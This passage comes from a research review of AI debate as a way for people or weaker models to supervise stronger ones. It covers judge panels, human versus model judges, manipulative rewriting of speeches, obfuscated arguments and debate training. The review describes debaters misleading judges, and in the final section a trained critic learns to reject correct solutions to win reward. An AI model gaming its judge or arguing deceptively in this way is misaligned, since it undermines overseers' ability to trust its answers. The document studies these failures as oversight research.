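| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43.2% | |
| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6% | 80% |
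| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 92% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Asking the judges to look again produced four fifths of the effect. Showing them their peers' reasons added 4.3 points of unanimity, though the longer prompt may explain part of that increase. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes were still towards the more common verdict. The judges behaved more like the vote counters described by Choi and colleagues than the careful readers described by Hu and colleagues, although they followed the majority more strongly than simple vote counting would predict.

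The loss of disagreement also weakens outside checks. The experiment included a program that ran a fifth of each candidate's tests, and its verdict replaced each judge's vote in turn. This changed the outcome in eight of 2,037 substitutions before the debate, all for the better, and in none after one round. A checking program should therefore be applied to the first verdicts, before the debate begins.

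This is a preprint by a single author, and the sample favours easy cases. A program dropped out whenever any judge gave a response the software could not read, which happened mostly on disputed programs. Of the programs lost by the first round, 31.1% had split the judges four to three, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The majority was already right on about 92% of the remaining programs, so debate could not improve accuracy much. One judge was involved in most of the losses, but unanimity still rose when that judge was excluded, from 55.4% to 95.3%. Unanimity also rose in a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, from 73.8% to 97.2%.

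### When members give up right answers

Agreement does more damage when models with correct answers switch to wrong ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested question-answering panels of three models, in ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion.

Discussion lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten combinations of models, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It lowered accuracy in seven combinations on MMLU and four on school mathematics. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on MMLU, with one Llama and two Mistral models. With three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, accuracy changed by less than one point on every set.

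Members switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would be rewarded only for correct answers, but this did not reduce such changes and sometimes increased them.

All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and stronger ones may be less easily swayed by the others. The mathematics results are also milder, perhaps because members can check a calculation themselves, while on a common-sense question they may have little to rely on except the others' answers.

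### Who speaks first and who speaks last

When debaters speak in turn, the last speaker can make a claim that nobody answers. If each debater in Marta's case gave one speech and the debater for B went second, the debater for A could not answer the line about spring by mentioning the hull.

Khan and colleagues avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time. However, neither can reply to the other within a round, so a rebuttal requires a second round. The final speeches still go unanswered, but both debaters get one.

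The second speaker has an advantage because it reads the first speaker's case before writing its own. To remove that advantage, the experimenter has to run the whole debate again with the other side starting, which doubles the computation. Swapping the two finished speeches on the page corrects only for a judge that favours whichever text comes first.

Speaking first can matter more in a panel of judges, because judges who speak in turn read the earlier verdicts before forming their own. If three judges are each right 60% of the time but the second and third always follow the first, the panel is right 60% of the time. If they voted independently, the majority would be right 64.8% of the time.

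ChatEval's panels did about equally well with sequential and simultaneous turns, but its 80 questions are too few to detect a small difference. Independent first verdicts also provide a vote to fall back on if the discussion goes badly.

### The cost of debate and when to hold one

A vote among *n* judges takes *n* model calls. If the judges then hold *r* rounds of discussion, the total is *n*(*r* + 1), so seven judges and three rounds need 28 calls instead of seven. The prompts also grow, because every judge reads the other six responses in each round.

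A debate with two debaters and three rounds takes six speeches and one verdict. Choosing each speech from 16 versions, as Khan and colleagues did, raises this to 96 speeches, plus the model calls that score them.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, tested an earlier system in which models argue assigned sides before a moderator. On six sets of questions, it used about four to six times as many tokens as a single reasoned answer and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 points. Hu and colleagues' judged debate used the same system and did worse than a vote, so using the tokens for several independent answers might have worked better.

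Debate corrects many answers but also spoils many, which the average gain doesn't show. On medical exam questions, it corrected 11.9% of the answers and changed 6.6% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9%. With a perfect rule for when to debate, only the 11.9% that debate corrects would be debated, and accuracy would reach 88.5%. On school mathematics, debate corrected 19.1% and spoiled 14.0%, so a perfect rule would add 14.0 points to the 5.1 that debate currently gains.

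iMAD is an attempt at such a rule:

1. A single model answers the question with its reasoning, argues for a plausible alternative, and then gives its final choice and its confidence in each side.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, readability and the type of question.
3. A small neural network combines these with the model's confidence into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the answer is probably right, or wrong in a way that debate would not fix.
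4. The system holds a debate only if the score falls below a threshold, which Fan and colleagues set using separate validation data.

The program uses more than confidence because models were often very confident in wrong answers. But Fan and colleagues trained the network only on whether each answer was right. Wrong answers have the same label whether or not a debate would correct them, so the network has to distinguish them by signs of hesitation.

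Fan and colleagues report that iMAD used up to 92% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%. These are the best results from six sets of questions and five comparison methods, so typical gains are smaller. The reduction in tokens depends mainly on how often the system holds a debate. On the medical questions, an ordinary answer takes about 650 tokens and a debate about 4,000. If one question in five went to debate, the average would be about 650 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 1,450 tokens, a little over a third of what debating every question would use. The self-criticism would add slightly to this average.

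A panel of judges can use a simpler signal, disagreement among their first verdicts, to decide whether to hold a discussion. This requires several verdicts to start with, whereas iMAD needs one response. It also means that the panel never discusses a question on which all the judges make the same mistake.

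## People and language models as judges, and what misleads them

Most of the experiments described so far used model judges. The results matter for human supervision only if people respond to the same arguments in a similar way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had 507 people and eight models judge the same claims, and collected more than 75,000 verdicts from the models.

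### How debate changed people's verdicts

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In one pair about supersonic passenger flight, the true claim is that the United States held back an existing market by banning such flights in the 1970s. The false claim is that the government funded research into them and gave up because they were not viable.

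Each false claim fits a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues first asked people about the general belief, and aimed for equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. They wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech, and had no sources that the judge didn't have. Each person judged one debate or one consultancy, and chose between the two claims both before and after.

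| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), and guessing doesn't explain it. Accuracy started below 50%, so people who simply guessed again would also have ended up closer to 50%, but they would have switched answers equally often whether they had been right or wrong. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After a consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%, so the consultant moved people about equally in both directions.

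These people still judged poorly with debate. Their accuracy of 57.6% over 92 verdicts is within the range that guessing could produce. Consultancy raised their confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 compared with 58 to 68, although it did not improve their accuracy.

People who were highly confident after a debate were right more often. Of all the people who judged a debate alone or before discussing it with others, 61.3% were right. Of those who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts.

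Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learn from a debate carries over to other claims. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which is not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because this final accuracy is almost the same as in the ordinary debates. But the true difference could be as large as about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so it remains unclear whether the benefit carries over.

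### How the same debates changed models' verdicts

The table shows how accurate each model was before and after reading the debates.

| Judge | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
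| Gemma 3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not significantly at the 5% level. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve, but this does not explain why some judges got worse.

Much of the small models' loss in accuracy came from the order of the speeches. Llama 3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first, which is better than before the debate, but 42.4% of the time when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

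Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy for only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Neither method improved its accuracy, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also gave the models a right or wrong general belief in their instructions, to imitate people who start out mistaken. The accuracy of people with a wrong general belief had risen from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, although this change is not significant on its own. None of the five larger models improved as much when given a wrong belief, and two became less accurate.

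| Judge told to hold a wrong general belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The small models also differed when their instructions contained a wrong belief. Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3-4B gained six to seven points, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.7% to 13.5%.

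A model that kept the wrong belief may have been following its instructions. The prompt told it to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. People had no such conflicting instructions, so the model imitates a mistaken person only imperfectly.

### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. For human judges, they formed 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate, and used a program to count the votes. In one version, the program weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. If two judges chose the first claim with confidence 40 and 45, and the third chose the second claim with confidence 95, the second claim would win by 95 to 85.

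The confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and the ordinary majority vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains are significant. After the debate, the weighted vote was ahead by only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence that weighting helps.

Voting also makes the effect of debate look larger. The individual members of these groups gained 13 points on average, while the groups gained 19. Majority voting alone can produce this difference. If three independent judges each improve from 45% to 58% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 42.5% to 61.9%, a gain of about 19 points.

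In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed it with one another in a chat room for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person discussed the debate with two models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not significant.

Every judge in the model panels had a right or wrong belief in its instructions. Half the panels had a majority with the wrong belief, which is why most of them started near 50%. The uniform panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the mixed ones used five models, with a different persona for each judge.

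| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uniform, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Three uniform, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Three uniform, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three uniform, discussion with forced agreement | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven uniform, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
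| Seven mixed, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Carro and colleagues report that no panel rule significantly improved the models' accuracy overall. Forcing the judges to agree made them significantly less accurate. Discussion did significantly help the mixed panels of seven, but half of that gain only recovered accuracy they had lost during the debate. The mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

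In the uniform panels, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven. The pattern reversed in mixed panels. In those with seven members, 11.1% of minorities with the right answer abandoned it, while 27.8% of those with the wrong answer adopted the right one.

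Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when all the judges are alike, and that judges with the wrong belief may have held to it more firmly. The gap in uniform panels of three is not significant, so it may not need either explanation.

### People with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Few people have strong opinions about the subjects in that experiment, but many do about COVID-19, which Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about it were true.

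People with a correct general view can still misjudge a specific claim. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judge could question both copies. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer. The table shows the judges' accuracy over 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

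| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate was most useful to people with mainstream views, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant. But debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the results differed mainly because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate.

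Consultants strongly influenced both groups. When a consultant argued against a judge's wrong answer, 75% of judges switched to the right one, and when a consultant argued against a right answer, 51% gave it up. People could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones only to some extent.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

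### Model judges with human-like personas

Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the claims while role-playing the study's participants. Each persona included a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and the human judges scored 70.1%.

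Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Rahman and colleagues showed GPT-4o, without a persona, the debates that people had judged. It agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time, which the researchers compare with the 50% expected from random verdicts. But two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes are unrelated. GPT-4o's agreement with people was only about ten points above that level.

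With the personas, the model's verdicts on debates agreed with people's 66.1% of the time, which was no improvement. The personas increased agreement only in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. A model that judges more accurately than the person it imitates is also a poor imitation of that person, though it may still be useful as a judge.

Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims too, but only with model judges. Their evidence about people with strong beliefs therefore comes from COVID-19 alone.

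### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that debate helps people and that consultancy with an assigned answer does not, but their results for models differ. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, every model judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with a difference of 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Carro and colleagues found no advantage of debate over consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, and debate made several of their models less accurate than they were on their own.

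The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. Rahman and colleagues mainly compared their model judges' accuracy after debate with their accuracy after consultancy. Carro and colleagues mainly compared each model's verdict after debate with its own earlier verdict, which is a harder test when most of the earlier verdicts are already correct. A judge can be more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy and still be less accurate than it was with no arguments.

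The debaters also differed in what they could tell the judge. Rahman and colleagues gave theirs sources to cite, so a judge could learn something new. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had only their own knowledge, much of which the judges shared. Carro and colleagues think this is also why their model judges gained so little compared with those in Khan and colleagues' experiments, who couldn't see the stories being debated. Human judges knew little about the claims, which would explain why they gained in both Rahman's study and Carro's.

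The assigned beliefs also differed in how directly they favoured an answer. A persona with sceptical views on vaccines can still judge a particular claim on its merits, but the general beliefs that Carro and colleagues assigned pointed directly to one of the two answers, and models gave the matching answer 87% of the time before the debate. This probably explains most of the gap between the personas' 78.5% and the 51 to 61% that the larger models with assigned beliefs averaged after debate.

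Both studies used GPT-4o as a judge, so the choice of judge does not fully explain the difference in their results. The debaters may matter more. Claude Opus 4.5 is much stronger than GPT-4o and may be better at defending a false claim. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### When the judge expects the model to be right

In both studies, the judge did not know which answer the debating model would have given if asked directly. In practice, a supervisor will often know this, and may trust the model because it is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people in this position.

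The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and could spend about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also saw advice from GPT-4 on what to look up. The researchers told everyone that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right.

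Participants were right 74% of the time without the advice and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all its answers without any research.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote that since nothing they found disputed the answer, they could only conclude that the AI was correct. But finding no contrary evidence is weak support for an answer if the search was unlikely to reveal a mistake. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions would have led a layperson towards the right answer.

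A debater arguing for the other answer could in principle supply the missing evidence. Recchia and colleagues tried a simple version of this in an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 and 192 people. People who could talk to the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The experiment did not include a debate in which the two sides replied to each other.

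Recchia and colleagues also warn that a person working with a model can outscore both the model and the person alone without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answer on the rest, where the model is right 75% of the time. The team scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, although the person has caught no mistakes outside their own knowledge. They think this strategy explains part of a 2022 result by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model's help beat both the model and unaided people on exam questions. In that experiment, longer conversations with the model were associated with less accurate answers.

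For this reason, they recommend comparing any method of supervision with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it believes. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which another method had done better. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both used assigned consultancy, so their results do not show whether another method can do better than open consultancy.

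### When one side argues manipulatively

A judge without a preference can still respond to how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with detective stories that have a known culprit. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, a model rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, while keeping to the facts of the story. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

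The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it, whether that side was making the true accusation or the false one. The average shift was somewhat less than ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of manipulation, which seemed to have similar effects, though none of the effects was significant on its own.

This is probably more than an ordinary debater would achieve by chance, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also told the model how to argue, so the experiment does not show that debaters would learn to do this in training.

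The evidence doesn't fully support the title, because the study didn't test consultancy, where a single adviser argues without an opponent. A manipulative adviser might mislead people even more in that setting, in which case debate would still be the safer choice.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than manipulation. People chose the real culprit about three fifths of the time when the true accusation came first and about two fifths of the time when it came second. However, each of the four stories had a fixed order, with the true accusation first in two and second in the other two, so the stories where it came first may have been easier.

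Fewer than a third of the participants who saw a manipulated debate could later say which side had used manipulation, but those who could were less likely to have chosen that side. People who cited physical evidence for their choice were right far more often than those who cited other things, such as motive. Asking judges to check the evidence for each accusation might therefore help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Careful readers may also be more likely both to notice evidence and to make better decisions.

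### How models and people rate debate speeches

The studies above measure whether a judge picks the true answer. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models' and people's ratings of the same 631 opening speeches on controversial topics, each about 600 words long. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems from 2021 or earlier produced the rest, some by joining together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5.

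Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 models rate the speeches and measured agreement in two ways. Weighted kappa measures how closely a model's scores match those of one person. Kendall's tau compares rankings. In its basic form, it is the share of speech pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Several models agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 agreed slightly more closely. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Above that size, newer or stronger models were not always better. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, matched people's rankings of the speeches less closely than some older models did.

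The strong models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B and people both gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A model judge like this could still replace a person for choosing the better of two speeches, but not for deciding whether a speech deserves a 3 or a 4.

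The two measures can therefore rank judges differently. Llama 3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the 70-billion-parameter version because its scores were spread more like people's, but a lower tau because its ranking was worse.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. The best judge from each of five model families, including families from companies other than OpenAI, rated these above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, and the models' agreement with people on older and weaker speeches does not guarantee that people would share this preference.

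The speeches also had no opposing speaker and no correct answer. A model can recognise a good speech as well as a person does, yet respond differently than a person would when a good speech defends a false claim.

### Whether a model can stand in for a human judge

A model cannot replace people in the final test of a protocol meant for human judges. Carro and colleagues would have concluded that debate did not help if they had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and that it did if they had tested only GPT-5.2. Neither model's results would have shown that people started near chance and improved with debate but not with consultancy.

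Results with model judges have predicted results with human judges better when the judge lacked the information needed to answer. In the experiments with hidden stories by Khan and colleagues, and in those on COVID-19 claims, both human and model judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Researchers who want to substitute a model for human judges should therefore first check that it cannot answer the questions on its own.

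Some features of a protocol, such as weighting votes by confidence, may work for one kind of judge but not the other. People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. But models that Carro and colleagues had given a wrong belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so weighting by confidence would favour their mistakes.

The main reason to use model judges is that they save time. An experiment needs roughly 1,500 verdicts per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two protocols when judges are right about 60% of the time. At the 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues report, people would need about 550 hours to produce both sets of verdicts. Models can do the same work quickly and so help to discard weak prompts and formats before people judge the rest.

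When a model stands in for human judges to compare protocols, its accuracy should change from one protocol to another in the same way as people's does. This matters more than whether the model is as accurate as people. Suppose people are right 70% of the time after debate and 60% after consultancy, while a model is right 80% of the time after both. The model is the better judge, but its results would give no reason to prefer debate, even though debate helps people more. Researchers can check for this by showing the same transcripts to a smaller number of people. Rahman and colleagues did the reverse, giving GPT-4o the debates that people had judged.

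If the final judge will be a model, as in most automatic grading, the test should use that model as judge, because human verdicts would be an imperfect substitute for the model's.

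## Training debaters on the judge's verdict

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Two copies of a model debate, and the judge's verdict is the reward. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so the model should improve by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. Most experiments so far, however, have used debaters that weren't trained to win debates.

In this plan, the debaters choose their own answers. The debates are meant only to teach the model to answer honestly, so once trained, it can answer questions without them. Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a debater does best by telling the truth, but if they are wrong, training teaches the model to mislead the judge.

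### What a limited judge could settle

Irving and colleagues support the plan with an argument from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a large range. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose a debater called Alice claims there are 173.

1. Alice says that 97 of the primes are below 512 and 76 are above it. The judge checks that these add up to 173.
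2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, which really contains 75.
3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. Bob again picks the wrong one.
4. After ten splits, one number remains. The judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge has done ten additions and tested one number. A range of about a billion numbers would need only 30 splits. If Alice had given the right total and counted every part correctly, Bob would have had no error to point to.

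The same idea applies to much more than counting. A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. If one model supplies a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In a debate, Alice needs an opening statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₂), she has a further statement *x*₃, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts her answer to the question *q*:

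∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With enough rounds, statements of this form cover a class called PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake in the step it checks. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

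### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could win only because he knew which half of the range was wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when neither debater knows.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to tell which, and that would take far too long.

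This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, an honest debater who challenges a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every argument that a debater calls flawed, because a dishonest critic can also call a sound argument flawed.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge, because searching for factors is obviously hard. They were more worried by their debates between people, where they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. An expert may know the answer through intuition or advanced concepts, but an argument that a layperson can follow has a quite different structure, so the expert's knowledge may not help to find the bad step.

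They conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or if it is robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. Two later proposals build on these ideas.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first debater writes out every step of its argument. The second debater reads the whole argument and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

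Some steps depend on human opinion. For example, when reviewing research on caffeine and learning, the first debater must decide whether to exclude a study as clearly flawed. It predicts that three quarters of people would call the study flawed. If the second debater objects, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. This version also requires that small errors in such predictions have little effect on the final answer.

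Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a person could check the full argument, given enough time, and that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step. The model must also be able to write the argument out, but according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that people can check may be too long for a model to produce even when its own reasoning is short.

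### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing a problem into parts, but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw.

1. A debater called the prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other debater, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
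4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the estimator judges the new parts. The prover gains points if these new estimates imply a change in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
5. In the last round, the judge decides on a claim directly.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Nine times out of ten, the prover will pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so the prover gains little by hiding the flaw.

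The proof that an honest prover can win needs two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly, and the argument must be stable. If each smaller answer changes with a probability of at most *ε*, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*,

where a small *ρ* means a stable argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, which gives *ρ* = 4. A proof with ten essential steps has *ρ* = 10. If each step fails 10% of the time and no two ever fail together, the proof always fails.

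The method needs stable arguments only to accept true claims. A dishonest prover gains little on average even with an unstable argument, but an honest prover loses if every argument it can find is unstable. The method therefore rejects some sound arguments, especially delicate ones such as mathematical proofs.

These guarantees also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep *q* small and fixed. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by using a new definition of stability.

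Both papers show which strategies would win, but not whether training would lead a model to find them. Experiments have to answer that question.

### Self-play with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first experiment in which debate training clearly made a judge more accurate. The debater, a small model called Llama 3-8B, first learned from transcripts of earlier debates by people and GPT-4 models. The debates were about stories from *QuALITY* that the judge could not see, and each debater defended an assigned position.

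The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts. Before this training, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

To train the debater, the researchers had it write two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. They continued the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's average final confidence in that side. If these averages are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model learns to prefer the first speech with probability

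1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

For example, if one speech leads to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target is about 80%. Training never uses the correct answers, so it rewards only what persuades the judge.

Training raised the debater's expected win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶) on 433 new questions. The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge. The consultant's success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

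The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all stages of training. In the second row, the judge reads a consultant's arguments for each answer in separate sessions, and a program averages the results.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, in separate sessions | 72% |
| Two consultants, together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The trained debater also quoted about twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, and almost all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. This suggests that having an opponent led the debater to present evidence, which probably explains much of the judge's improvement.

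The debater's new skills also worked on another judge. Across different stages of training, its win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For the consultant, the correlation was only 0.51, so it may have learned tactics that suited one particular judge.

These results are encouraging, but four points is a small gain, and the debaters could easily help a judge who could not see the story. Because the debaters were assigned their positions, the model could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers, which was the original purpose of the plan.

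### When the critic learns to win unfairly

A 2026 research update describes training on competition mathematics problems with proposer-critic debates, where the model chooses its own answers. Qwen3-30B played both debaters, and the weaker Llama 3.1-8B was the judge. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to set the debaters' rewards.

The proposer solved more new problems as training went on. It did better than a proposer trained without a critic, but worse than one rewarded from the answer key. These differences mostly disappeared when Qwen3-30B was also the judge. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training, so the critic could do little to improve its verdicts.

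Meanwhile, the weak judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 training steps in the longer version of the debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to argue forcefully against solutions whether or not they were wrong. The rules encouraged this, since the critic always gained from a rejection and spoke last.

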